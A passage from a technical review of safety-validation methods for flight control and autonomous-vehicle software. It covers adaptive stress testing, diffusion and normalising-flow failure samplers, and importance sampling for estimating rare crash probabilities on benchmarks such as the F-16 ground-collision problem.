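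A variant of the method ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, and rewarded the adversary when only one failed. From 2,700 starts, keeping the ten best flights from each, the researchers found 28 flights in which only ACAS X failed. Reversing the roles gave 39 in which only TCAS failed, which they describe as 39 percent more failures. Counting starts is better, because flights from the same start may be near copies. The failures came from 10 starts for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, a larger difference. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 20.

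Random simulation is better than stress testing for measuring the difference in risk between ACAS X and TCAS. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, near collisions were 17 percent less likely with ACAS X. Stress tests help explain why some still happen.

### Small drones and flight plans

ACAS sXu is the version for small drones, and it defines a near collision as two aircraft coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype using proximal policy optimisation, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, which performed significantly better than tree search.

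In a later test, the adversary controlled turning, climbing and forward acceleration, and the drones followed advisories after a one-second delay. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, report that the adversary caused a near collision in 97 percent of attempts. They give no comparable rate for random commands, and no probabilities for the failures. The 97 percent rate therefore shows that the adversary had learned to cause near collisions, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the drones.

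In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023) used adaptive stress testing on software that had learned to keep aircraft apart.

Moss and colleagues tested a different kind of software, the part of a flight management system that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path. The adversary chose 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the wind at each. A failure meant that the length of a turn in the predicted path differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. Each method had 5,000 runs:

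| Method | Failures | Run of first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random waypoints and wind | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst results so far. It did better than random sampling, but adaptive stress testing found over 180 times as many failures.

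Moss and colleagues changed the reward to favour severe failures. A safe run scores log p − d, while a failure scores 100 × (log p − d), where d is negative and falls further as the error grows. Multiplying by 100 raises the score only if log p − d is positive. Suppose log p is −200. Under their formula for d, a 20-foot error gives d = −69 and a score of about −13,000, whereas a safe run with the same probability and d = 400 scores −600. The adversary would therefore avoid that failure. This reward is suitable for finding gross errors, but it could steer a search away from mild and quite likely ones.

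### What carries over to flight control

None of these experiments tests a flight envelope. The ACAS X simulation doesn't include angle of attack in the aircraft's state, so the aircraft can't stall, and the flight-plan test doesn't simulate aircraft motion.

A tester can apply the same formulation to ground collision and stall by replacing the distance between aircraft with height above the ground or the margin to the critical angle of attack. Searching over seeds would also let a manufacturer supply its flight control software as a compiled program and keep the design private. The ACAS X timing failures have a close counterpart in ground collision avoidance, where a correct pull-up can come too late.

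The success rates don't apply to the F-16 tests of Delecki and colleagues, which have 1,200 disturbances, compared with at most 300 command values in a 50-step encounter between two aircraft. The closest distance may also be a poorer guide near a stall, where the motion is so sensitive. Delecki and colleagues have since run adaptive stress testing on the F-16 benchmark as a comparison for their diffusion sampler.

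### Why the search settles on one failure mode

The 4,394 flight-plan failures represent a smaller number of distinct defects. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some cases may differ only slightly. After about 500 runs, the search had begun to exploit failures it had already found.

This follows from the objective, which has one best answer. Lipkis and Agogino identify it as the mode, or peak, of the failure distribution. In tree search, a branch that leads to a crash gets a high Q, so the algorithm visits it more often and has fewer flights left for other branches. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because even a perfect optimiser only has to find the most likely failure. A tester who has found a late pull-up may therefore never see a stall that is slightly less likely.

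The simplest way to find more than one kind of failure is to start many searches from different conditions. The ACAS X tests did this and found several kinds, but it takes a lot of computation, and most of the searches can still end at the same common failure mode. Corso and colleagues mention adding a term to the objective that rewards coverage of untried disturbances. The tester then has to decide how much to favor variety over likelihood.

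Lipkis and Agogino argue that a learned policy can represent several failure modes because it chooses each disturbance based on the aircraft's current state. An early gust may push the aircraft towards a stall instead of a late pull-up, and the policy can then continue towards that failure. This seems right if training covered both kinds of state. But if every run starts from the same state, a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state will produce the same failure every time, unless something else in the simulation is random.

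Sorting failures into categories can show that hundreds of them share a cause, but it can't reveal a failure mode that the search never found. Lee and colleagues sorted 18 encounters by hand, which wouldn't be feasible for 4,394, and they suggest an automated method for larger sets.

### Why one flight's likelihood is not a failure probability

Lee and colleagues give the encounter with the badly timed climb a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. They call this an unnormalised measure of likelihood, useful for comparing one flight with another, so it is not the probability of such a collision.

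The failure probability sums over all disturbance sequences that end in failure, but the search returns only one. In the 12-second dive, the most likely crash has a density of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The total movement of the air has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5 metres, so the probability that the air sinks by at least 6 metres is 4.2 percent.

Density also depends on units. Measuring gusts in feet per second instead of metres per second makes the density of the same crash about 1.6 million times smaller, while the probability stays at 4.2 percent. Changing units can also change how flights of different lengths rank against each other, because every extra step multiplies in another density. Flights of equal length keep their ranking.

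Even a correct ranking of flights can put failure modes in the wrong order. Suppose the controller has a second flaw that causes a crash if the air sinks at 0.3 metres per second or more in each of the 12 seconds. The most likely crash of this kind lowers the log-probability by only 0.54, compared with 1.5 for the original failure, so adaptive stress testing would return it first. But the air sinks that fast in all 12 seconds only about once in 100,000 dives, and the original failure is over 4,000 times as common.

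To decide which flaw matters more, a tester has to sample many failures of each kind and weight them by how often they would occur. A trained adversary can still help with this. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide this kind of sampling.

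## Sampling many different failures with diffusion models

A tester who wants to see every kind of failure, each about as often as it would occur, needs samples from the failure distribution. This is the disturbance model restricted to the sequences that cause failure:

p*(x) ∝ p(x) if ρ(x) ≤ r_fail, and 0 otherwise

where x is a whole disturbance sequence, p(x) is its density under the disturbance model, ρ(x) is the robustness of the resulting flight and r_fail is the failure threshold. Random simulation samples this distribution correctly if the tester throws away every safe flight, but when failures are rare that means throwing away nearly everything.

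Fitting a simple curve to the known failures doesn't work well either. Suppose an autopilot crashes the aircraft when the measured roll angle is 3 degrees too high or too low. A single bell curve fitted to both kinds of crash peaks at zero error, where the aircraft is safe. Delecki and colleagues' method, Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS), uses a diffusion model because diffusion models can represent much more complicated shapes.

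### From noise to a disturbance sequence

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Training starts from a known disturbance sequence x₀, which for the F-16 is a list of 1,200 numbers. A fixed formula repeatedly shrinks the numbers a little and adds noise:

x_k = √(1 − β_k) · x_(k−1) + √β_k · ε

Here ε is a list of independent Gaussian numbers and β_k sets the amount of noise at step k. For example, with β_k = 0.02, a step multiplies each number by about 0.99 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. After enough steps, almost nothing of the original remains.

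A neural network then learns to take the steps in the other direction. To generate a new sequence, the tester starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies

x_(k−1) = μ_θ(x_k, k, r) + √β_k · ε

where μ_θ is the network's estimate of a slightly cleaner sequence.

The number r lets the tester target failures. During training, the network receives each sequence together with r, the robustness of the resulting flight. If crashes tend to follow a positive roll error just before the pull-up, the network learns to associate low values of r with that pattern. The tester can then set r to the failure threshold, and the network will turn new noise into a sequence that resembles the ones that caused crashes.

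The starting noise helps determine which kind of crash the model generates. In the roll example, each step pushes the noise further towards positive or negative errors, depending on which way it already leans, so few sequences end up in the safe region between.

### Lowering the threshold round by round

The network needs examples of crashes to learn from, and at first there are hardly any. In the F-16 test only about one random flight in 9,000 hits the ground, so a first batch of 10,000 contains roughly one crash. DiFS gets around this by learning from the closest calls and working downwards. With the F-16 settings, it goes as follows:

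1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the disturbance model, simulate a flight with each, and train the network on the results.
2. Rank the flights by robustness and set a threshold so that the worst 30 percent fall at or below it.
3. Pick 10,000 target values of r, spread evenly between failure and the threshold, and generate a sequence for each.
4. Simulate these flights, add them to the saved data, and lower the threshold to the worst 30 percent of the new batch.
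5. Retrain the network on saved flights with low enough robustness, from this round and earlier ones.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure, which happens once at least 30 percent of a batch crashes.

Suppose robustness is a flight's lowest altitude, and 30 percent of the random flights pass below 200 feet. The next targets lie between 0 and 200 feet. If 30 percent of the new flights pass below 120 feet, the targets after that lie between 0 and 120 feet.

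The number of rounds grows slowly as failures get rarer. If the network perfectly reproduced the flights below each threshold, every round would reach a set of flights 0.3 times as probable as the previous one. Eight rounds would be enough to reach a failure with a probability of one in 9,000, and the F-16 budget of 100,000 simulations allows ten. Setting targets below the current threshold can speed this up, because the network may extrapolate to crashes that are rare in its training data.

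Extrapolation can also skew the mix of failures. The published training step doesn't weight generated sequences by their probability under the disturbance model, which would be harmless if the network generated disturbances in their true proportions for each value of r. But its early samples are only approximate, and they become training data for later rounds, so a failure mode that it happens to overproduce may stay overproduced. The main evidence that the samples are representative is therefore a comparison with crashes from random simulation.

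Delecki and colleagues used a two-dimensional toy problem to test the value of conditioning on r. Training took about four rounds with r as an input and eight without it. Sample quality improved only slightly.

### The F-16 comparison

In the main experiment, the F-16 starts its dive at 600 feet, 30 degrees nose-down and rolled 20 degrees, with noise in the six attitude and rotation measurements. Delecki and colleagues gave DiFS and two other methods the same number of simulations and trained each with five random seeds.

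One baseline was the cross-entropy method, which here drew disturbances from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. The other was adaptive stress testing, which used a deep reinforcement learning algorithm to choose disturbances that would cause failures.

For the ground truth, the researchers ran ten million random flights, which took the equivalent of 4.7 days on one processor core. They compared 1,000 of the resulting crashes with 1,000 samples from each trained method, using two measures from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020). Both measures start with a sphere around each true crash, just large enough to reach the fifth-nearest other true crash.

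- Density is the average number of spheres that a generated sample falls into, divided by five. It is high when the samples lie where true crashes are common, and it can exceed 1.
- Coverage is the fraction of spheres that contain at least one generated sample. It is low when the method misses part of the failure distribution.

Naeem and colleagues calculated that a perfect sampler would have an expected density of 1 and, with five neighbours, an expected coverage of about 1 − 1/2⁵, or 0.969. Failure rate, the third measure in the comparison, is the fraction of generated samples that cause a crash.

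| | DiFS | Cross-entropy | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.886 ± 0.031 | 0.742 ± 0.361 | 0.156 ± 0.302 |
| Coverage | 0.981 ± 0.005 | 0.341 ± 0.359 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Failure rate | 0.687 ± 0.035 | 0.424 ± 0.411 | 0.410 ± 0.489 |
| Hours | 7.59 | 0.66 | 12.85 |

DiFS clearly performs best. Its coverage score is the highest possible, though its density score suggests that somewhat too many of its samples lie where true crashes are sparse. To collect 1,000 crashes, random simulation needs about nine million flights, while DiFS needs 100,000 for training and then about 1,500 more.

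The small spreads across seeds may matter even more than the averages. Cross-entropy did well with some seeds and badly with others, and a tester without ground truth wouldn't know whether a given run was good or bad. For adaptive stress testing, a failure rate of 0.410 ± 0.489 is about what five runs would give if nearly every flight crashed in two of them and almost none crashed in the other three.

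Cross-entropy was more than 11 times as fast as DiFS with the same number of simulations, so DiFS presumably spent most of its 7.59 hours training the network and generating samples. This overhead would matter much less with a slow, detailed simulator.

The comparison is a little unfair to adaptive stress testing, which searches only for the most likely failure. If the noise is Gaussian, that failure isn't typical, because it is the crash that needs the least noise. The squares of 1,200 random errors, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 1,200 and almost never to less than 1,000. The most likely crash may therefore look unlike any crash in the random sample. Even so, a coverage of 0.002 is very low, and the uneven failure rate shows that some of the searches didn't work.

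Coverage is also insensitive to rare failure modes. If a certain kind of stall accounts for one crash in 1,000, it will appear about once in the reference set, and a sampler that misses it loses only 0.001 in coverage. Enlarging the reference set soon becomes impractical. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, collecting 1,000 true crashes would take about 1,300 years on the same processor core. In the experiments in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), density became unreliable as the number of samples grew.

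### Only one visible group of F-16 crashes

The F-16 result is weaker evidence of diversity than the coverage figure suggests. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate groups of disturbances with two techniques that compress many numbers into a few. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, and UMAP can also pick up curved patterns. They found separate groups in only two of their test problems, a balancing pendulum and a lunar lander, and not in the F-16 problem.

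The F-16 experiment shows that DiFS can reproduce the spread of one group of crashes, each described by 1,200 numbers. It doesn't show that DiFS would find both a late pull-up and a stall. Every flight had the same start and the same type of noise, so the test was unlikely to produce much variety. The published failures are all ground collisions.

The data may still contain several kinds of crash. Two mechanisms that differ only in a few readings just before the pull-up could be hard to separate among 1,200 noisy numbers. A more direct approach would be to sort the crashes by what the aircraft did, for example whether its wings were level, whether the pull-up had begun, and how high the angle of attack went.

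The lunar lander is better evidence that DiFS can find more than one failure mode. DiFS achieved a coverage of 0.876 there, compared with 0.031 for adaptive stress testing, and cross-entropy produced no failures. But the two failure modes in both the lander and pendulum experiments are close to mirror images. Constant measurement errors make the lander drift off the landing pad to one side or the other, and the pendulum falls left or right. A stall and a late pull-up are more likely to differ greatly in how often they happen, which these experiments don't test.

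### Different starting conditions and a common failure that drowns out the rest

DiFS learns failures from one fixed starting point, so a tester interested in another altitude or dive angle would have to retrain it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by giving the network the initial state as another input. The method was tested on a simulated car crossing an intersection, with noise in the car's measurements of a second vehicle's position and velocity. The positions and speeds of both vehicles varied from run to run.

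| Second vehicle comes from | Random failure rate | Sampler's failure rate | Sampler's coverage | Cross-entropy's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21% | 0.80 | No failures found |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The sampler produced collisions about 150,000 times as often as random simulation when the second vehicle came from the south, but only about six times as often when it came from the north, after 90 hours of training. This may be partly because the car's destination and the second vehicle's behaviour were also random, so the same noise sequence could cause a collision in one run and not in the next. Wang and colleagues also point to a trade-off, since a sampler that tries more varied disturbances will try more that cause no failure.

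A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), contains probably the most useful warning for anyone testing aircraft. The researchers first tried to train one network for all four directions. Failures from the north, which are about 500 times as common as those from the south, quickly dominated the training data, and the network missed the others. The researchers then switched to a separate network for each direction.

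A sampler is supposed to behave this way to some extent. If ground collisions are 500 times as common as stalls, even a perfect sampler will return only about two stalls in every 1,000 failures. Sampling in proportion to likelihood is right for estimating risk but poor for cataloguing everything that can go wrong. A tester who wants such a catalogue should train separate samplers for stall, overload and ground collision, each with its own robustness measure. This still won't reveal a rare failure mode within one of these categories.

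Wang and colleagues also compressed the network's 1,000 denoising steps into one, which cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28. Coverage fell in all four cases, including a drop from 0.90 to 0.20 with the second vehicle coming from the north. The faster sampler therefore lost much of the variety in its samples. It still helped a driving planner that samples possible collisions while it drives and tries to avoid them. The planner had 11 collisions in 130,000 simulations, compared with 29 for the standard controller.

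### A commercial truck

These systems are all simple academic ones. Warner and colleagues ran DiFS and adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of it. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the true collision rate under such noise is unlikely to be above about 0.15 percent.

| | DiFS | Adaptive stress testing |
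|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions in 300 test runs | 3% | 95% |
| Computing cost per collision in testing | $0.52 | $0.02 |
| Average log-probability of the noise | −1,491 | −2,870 |

Adaptive stress testing was far better at causing collisions, but the collisions DiFS found were more likely. The difference in log-probability partly reflects when the collisions happened, because the total stops accumulating at impact. Even so, this result is odd because adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures. The reward probably explains it, since the adversary was penalized at least 5,000 points for a safe run and so could benefit from giving up thousands of points of log-probability to ensure a crash.

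DiFS had only 1,000 training runs here, a hundredth of what it had for the F-16, so its 3 percent failure rate may be due more to the small number of runs than to the method. But 1,000 runs is a realistic limit when each one takes most of a minute. An engineer with a similar limit who just needs an example of a failure should probably start with adaptive stress testing.

Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more diverse failures. They may well be right, but DiFS produced only nine collisions in the test, and there were no random failures against which to measure its coverage. To analyze failure patterns, they instead used 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They found three groups, and replaying the typical noise sequence from each group caused collisions again, including in similar scenarios.

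They also checked whether the truck could still have avoided each of the nine collisions. In four, stopping in time would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, which the truck can't do. They attribute the other five to the planner. A similar check would be useful for aircraft, because a crash that no controller could have avoided isn't evidence of a flaw in the recovery logic.

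### Reusing a model for different failures

DiFS trains its network towards one definition of failure. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, instead train a diffusion model once, on pairs of inputs and the system behaviour that followed. They then steer it towards failures by sampling from

p_β(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(β · S(z))

where z is an input together with the predicted behaviour, S is a learned score that should be higher for failures, and β controls how hard the search pushes. If failures have a probability of one in 10,000 under the model and every failure scores at least 12/β above every safe run, at least 94 percent of samples will be failures. Real scores won't separate the two so cleanly, but the method helps as long as failures tend to score higher.

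To test an aircraft for stall instead of ground collision, the tester could change the score and keep the diffusion model. The real simulator runs every selected input, so an error in the learned model can waste a simulation but can't create a false failure. Khandait and colleagues report results that match or beat existing methods on benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, the annual competition that includes the F-16. But they aim to find a violation, and they warn that a large β can magnify the model's errors, so the samples may not represent how failures would occur in operation.

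### Normalising flows

A normalising flow also turns Gaussian noise into samples, but through a function that can run in both directions. If x = T(u), where u is the noise, the density of a generated sample is

q(x) = p_u(u) · |det J_T(u)|⁻¹

where p_u is the density of the noise and J_T is the matrix of derivatives of T, whose determinant measures how much the function stretches space around u. The tester can therefore calculate exactly how likely the flow was to generate each sample. This is useful for estimating failure probabilities, because the estimate has to correct for how often the sampler chose each disturbance. An ordinary diffusion model doesn't give this number so directly.

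Delecki and colleagues chose diffusion partly because two earlier flow methods, including the one in *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation* (2023), need a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in each disturbance would change the outcome. Flight control software that switches between modes, or that is supplied as a compiled program, may not allow this calculation.

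Some newer flows don't have this requirement. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains a mixture of samplers using only the simulator's outputs. Its training objective includes a term that pushes the samplers apart so that they don't all converge on the same failure mode. On a two-dimensional problem with four separate failure regions, four samplers estimated the failure probability to within about 1 to 3 percent. With two samplers the error was 38 to 51 percent, and taking 20 times as many samples per round barely reduced it. A tester would therefore need to allow for enough failure modes in advance, which is hard when the test is meant to discover them. All five test problems in the paper are mathematical functions, with at most 300 dimensions.

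Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) also used the F-16 to test a normalizing flow in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. They varied the aircraft's initial state and trained the flow on the outcomes of a million simulated recoveries. They then used the cross-entropy method to search for failures in the flow's input noise, where simple bell curves fit the failures better than they do among aircraft states. Coverage was 0.586, compared with 0.023 for the same search run directly on the aircraft states, but the method still underestimated the failure probability by about 61 percent.

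This figure isn't comparable with the 0.981 for DiFS, because the disturbances and the definition of failure are different. Kruse and colleagues specified their two failure regions beforehand, using high-pitch and low-altitude outcomes from the training data. Failures were also fairly common, at about one in 230, so the million training flights would have contained around 4,300 of them, compared with about one if the failure rate had been one in a million.

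Researchers are starting to use diffusion models to estimate probabilities as well. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and Williams (2026) guide a population of weighted samples towards a rare event and use the weights to estimate its probability. On a climate model, their estimates were accurate for events as rare as one in 100,000, and the method was between 9 and 1,413 times as fast as random sampling. These are probabilities under the diffusion model, which replaces the climate simulator here. An aircraft tester who replaced the flight simulator with a diffusion model would have to check separately that it represents rare crashes accurately.

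## Estimating how often failures would occur

Plain Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the failure probability of any controller, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it makes failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate for this. The correction is exact in theory, but in practice the estimate is usually too low if the sampler has missed one of the ways the aircraft can fail.

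### What it costs to count crashes

If the true failure probability is P, then N random flights produce about NP crashes, and the estimate has a relative standard error of

√((1 − P)/(NP))

Estimating a failure probability P with a relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 100/P flights. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule as 10^(r+2) runs for a probability of 10^(−r).

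A tester may only need to show that the probability P of a crash per flight is below some limit. The chance of no crash in N flights is (1 − P)^N, which drops to 5 percent when P is about 3/N. So if N flights produce no crash, the tester can be 95 percent confident that P is below about 3/N. If one of the N flights crashes, that bound rises to 4.7/N.

The F-16 benchmark runs quickly. The random flights in the diffusion study by Delecki and colleagues took about 0.041 seconds each on one processor core. At that speed, the costs are:

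| Failure probability | Flights without a crash to bound it | Time on one core | Flights to measure it within 10% | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 20 minutes | 1 million | 11 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1.4 days | 100 million | 47 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3.9 years | 100 billion | 129 years |

### How importance sampling corrects for its own bias

Importance sampling draws flights from a different distribution, q, in which crashes are common. Let τ be a flight, p(τ) its probability density under the disturbance model, and F(τ) a function that equals 1 if the flight crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Then

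P = ∫ F(τ) p(τ) dτ = ∫ F(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · q(τ) dτ

The second integral is an average over flights drawn from q, so N of these flights give the estimate

P̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(τᵢ) F(τᵢ), with w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

The ratio w is the flight's weight. The formula is valid as long as q gives some probability to every crash that could happen under p.

Suppose an aircraft crashes whenever a single gust exceeds five standard deviations, an event with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling would take about 350 million flights to estimate that probability to within 10 percent. A tester could instead draw the gusts from a bell curve centred on five standard deviations, so that half the flights crash. If the tester weights each crash by e^(12.5 − 5x), where x is the gust in standard deviations, about 570 flights give the same accuracy.

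The ideal q is the failure distribution. Its density is p(τ)/P for every crash, so every weight equals P and one flight would give the exact answer. Calculating this density requires already knowing P, but learned samplers, including the diffusion models described earlier, are trained to approximate it.

### Why a missed failure mode lowers the estimate

If the same aircraft also crashes in downward gusts of more than five standard deviations, the true crash probability doubles, but the sampler still draws almost only upward gusts. It would produce a downward gust that strong about once in 10²³ flights, and that crash would have a weight of at least 2 × 10¹⁶. The estimate is unbiased because, over endless repetitions, these weights would make up exactly for the missing half. In any experiment that someone could run, however, the estimate will be about half the true probability.

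The standard error doesn't reveal missed failures, because testers calculate it from the flights they have drawn. Repeating the experiment doesn't help either. In their work on failure probability, Delecki and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a pendulum that could fall to either side, but the method only learned to push it one way. Over ten trials, its estimates averaged 54 percent too low, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, so a tester would probably trust them.

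In Kruse and colleagues' F-16 study with normalizing flows, the 61 percent underestimate varied even less, by only about 0.1 percentage points over 20 trials. When the researchers searched directly among aircraft states, their estimate was practically zero.

Importance sampling can also overestimate the failure rate. If q is spread too widely, a few crashes may have very large weights, and one of these can dominate the average. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures form several separate regions.

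A more flexible q can help. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses a mixture of eight bell curves as q on an F-16 problem that counts both ground collisions and stalls as failures. A stall means an angle of attack of 25 degrees or more. (The published formula uses the lowest angle of attack in the flight, presumably a misprint for the highest.) The aircraft starts at 950 feet, about 30 degrees nose-down. The roll and pitch measurements have errors that drift instead of being independent at each step, which is more realistic for a faulty sensor.

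The problem has 202 random inputs, so fully describing the shape of one bell curve takes 20,503 numbers. In each round, the researchers fitted a mixture of eight bell curves to the worst fifth of 10,000 flights, or about 250 flights per curve. They therefore let each curve stretch in only eight directions, which takes about 1,600 numbers to describe. These simplified mixtures gave the most accurate estimates of failure probability on all five test problems, including the F-16.

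### Choosing disturbances from the aircraft's state

The F-16 tests with 1,200 sensor errors need a different approach, because fitting a distribution to all the errors at once is very hard. Delecki and colleagues use a neural network that takes the aircraft's current state, described by 13 numbers, and outputs a bell curve for the next six sensor errors. The simulation draws errors from this curve, advances one step and calls the network again.

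The aerodynamics and the controller are the same under p and q, so they cancel out of the weight. What remains is

w(τ) = Π d(x_t | s_t)/q(x_t | s_t)

where d is the disturbance model, q is the network's distribution, x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state. Small differences add up quickly. If q makes the errors at each of 200 steps 5 percent more likely, the flight's weight is about 1/17,000.

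Training goes as follows:

1. Train the network to reproduce the disturbance model, so that the first flights are ordinary random ones.
2. Simulate a batch of flights, store their outcomes and weights, and keep the batch as the current set.
3. Simulate a new batch with the network choosing the errors, and store those results too.
4. Pair each new flight with one from the current set and give both a score. If the new flight has the higher score, it replaces the old one. If not, it still replaces it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores.
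5. Adjust the network to make the errors in the current set more likely.
6. Repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then estimate the failure probability from all the stored flights, counting only actual failures.

The score in step 4 is

w(τ) / (1 + e^(−(f − γ)/β))

where f measures how close the flight came to failure, γ is the failure threshold and β is 0.01. The denominator is close to 1 for a clear failure, 2 at the threshold and very large for a safe flight. Near misses therefore get some credit, and the set can move towards failure before it contains a crash. The weight in the numerator favours flights that are likely in operation over those that the network merely finds easy to produce.

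Step 5 heavily penalises the network for giving a very low probability to any flight in the current set. This encourages it to cover all the failures found so far, as importance sampling requires. But the network generates all the new flights, so a kind of failure it never produces can't enter the set.

### The F-16 result

Ten million random flights gave a reference crash probability of 6.59 × 10⁻⁵. This corresponds to about 659 crashes, so the reference is uncertain by about 4 percent. Each method then had ten trials of 50,000 flights each. Plain sampling should produce about three crashes per trial.

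| Method | Pendulum, mean error | F-16, mean error | F-16, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −39% | +39% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | −54% | +63% | 113% |
| Reinforcement learning | −41% | −91% | 94% |
| State-dependent method | −4% | +6% | 9% |

The state-dependent method was by far the most accurate. The comparison slightly exaggerates its advantage over plain sampling, whose trials seem to have had unusually large errors by chance. With 3.3 crashes expected per trial, plain sampling should have a mean absolute error of about 44 percent, but the observed error was 74 percent. The state-dependent method is still five times as accurate as plain sampling would be with a 44 percent error. Plain sampling would need about 1.2 million flights to match it, which would take about 14 hours on one core with this simulator.

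The other two learned methods did worse than plain sampling on the F-16. Reinforcement learning gave estimates that averaged 91 percent too low, both in this test and in one of mid-air collision avoidance. A tester who replaces plain sampling with a learned method can therefore get a less accurate estimate from the same number of runs.

### How a roll error delays the pull-up

The state-dependent method also identified how the crashes happen, which is through the late pull-up described earlier. The error in the measured roll angle grows just before the pull-up, so the controller still measures a bank and keeps correcting it while the aircraft descends. At the benchmark's usual speed, an aircraft diving at 27 degrees loses about 25 feet for every tenth of a second of delay.

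The cross-entropy method couldn't time its errors this way, because it used the same distribution at every step. Suppose a crash requires a roll error of two standard deviations at each of ten critical steps. Adding the error only at those steps lowers the log-probability of the flight by 20, while adding it at all 200 steps lowers it by 400. In the experiment, the cross-entropy method's average disturbance stayed small, and Delecki and colleagues suggest that its distribution had to be very wide to include the crashes. That would produce very uneven weights, which fits the method's erratic F-16 estimates.

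The diffusion study by Delecki and colleagues gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for what looks like the same problem. Both figures come from ten million random flights, so chance can't explain the 1.7-fold difference, but the starting conditions probably do. The aircraft in the diffusion study starts slightly higher but dives more steeply, so by the earlier approximation it can delay its pull-up by only about 1.1 seconds instead of 1.35. It also starts with 2 degrees less bank, which should help slightly. Neither paper gives the size of its sensor noise, so different noise may account for part of the gap.

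Each figure is therefore the probability of a crash from one particular dive. To find the risk in operation, a tester would have to average these probabilities over the dives that pilots actually get into, then multiply by how often such dives happen.

### A landing with a known answer

Plain sampling can check an importance-sampling estimate at probabilities around 10⁻⁵, but much rarer failures require a very large number of samples. Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA, avoided this by choosing a problem they could solve by hand. A small aircraft approaches a runway with a random sideways offset and never steers, while a gust moves it sideways at each of ten steps. A failure is a landing more than one unit from the centreline.

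The starting offset has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each gust one of 0.03. The final position is therefore a bell curve with a standard deviation of

√(0.1² + 10 × 0.03²) = 0.138

One unit is 7.25 standard deviations, so the failure probability, counting both sides of the runway, is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would produce about one failure in 2.5 trillion landings.

The researchers trained an adversary for 25,000 landings, using a version of the adaptive stress testing reward. They then simulated ten million more landings to estimate the probability of failure. In these, each ordinary gust had a 5 percent chance of being left unchanged and was otherwise shifted by an amount the adversary chose. The estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19 percent too low, but the difference is well within the standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

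This is impressive accuracy for such a rare failure, but the problem is about as easy as it could be. No controller resists the adversary, so it only has to keep pushing the aircraft in whichever direction it is already off course. It learned to do this on both sides of the runway because the starting offset varied. An aircraft that steers would correct its course, and the best attack might depend on details of the controller that are hard to learn. Lipkis and Agogino warn that partly trained adversaries consistently give underestimates, which tend to get worse over longer flights.

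Mixing in ordinary gusts keeps the weight from any single step below 1/0.05 = 20. But the weights multiply, so the limit rises to about 10¹³ over ten steps and would be about 10²⁶⁰ over the 200 steps of an F-16 flight. Lipkis and Agogino later turned to Markov chain sampling, partly to avoid the instability that such large weights can cause.

### When each simulation is expensive

These methods use tens of thousands of simulations or more. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, aim for fewer than a thousand. Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested inputs and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It only needs to know whether each run passed or failed. In every round, it picks three new inputs to simulate:

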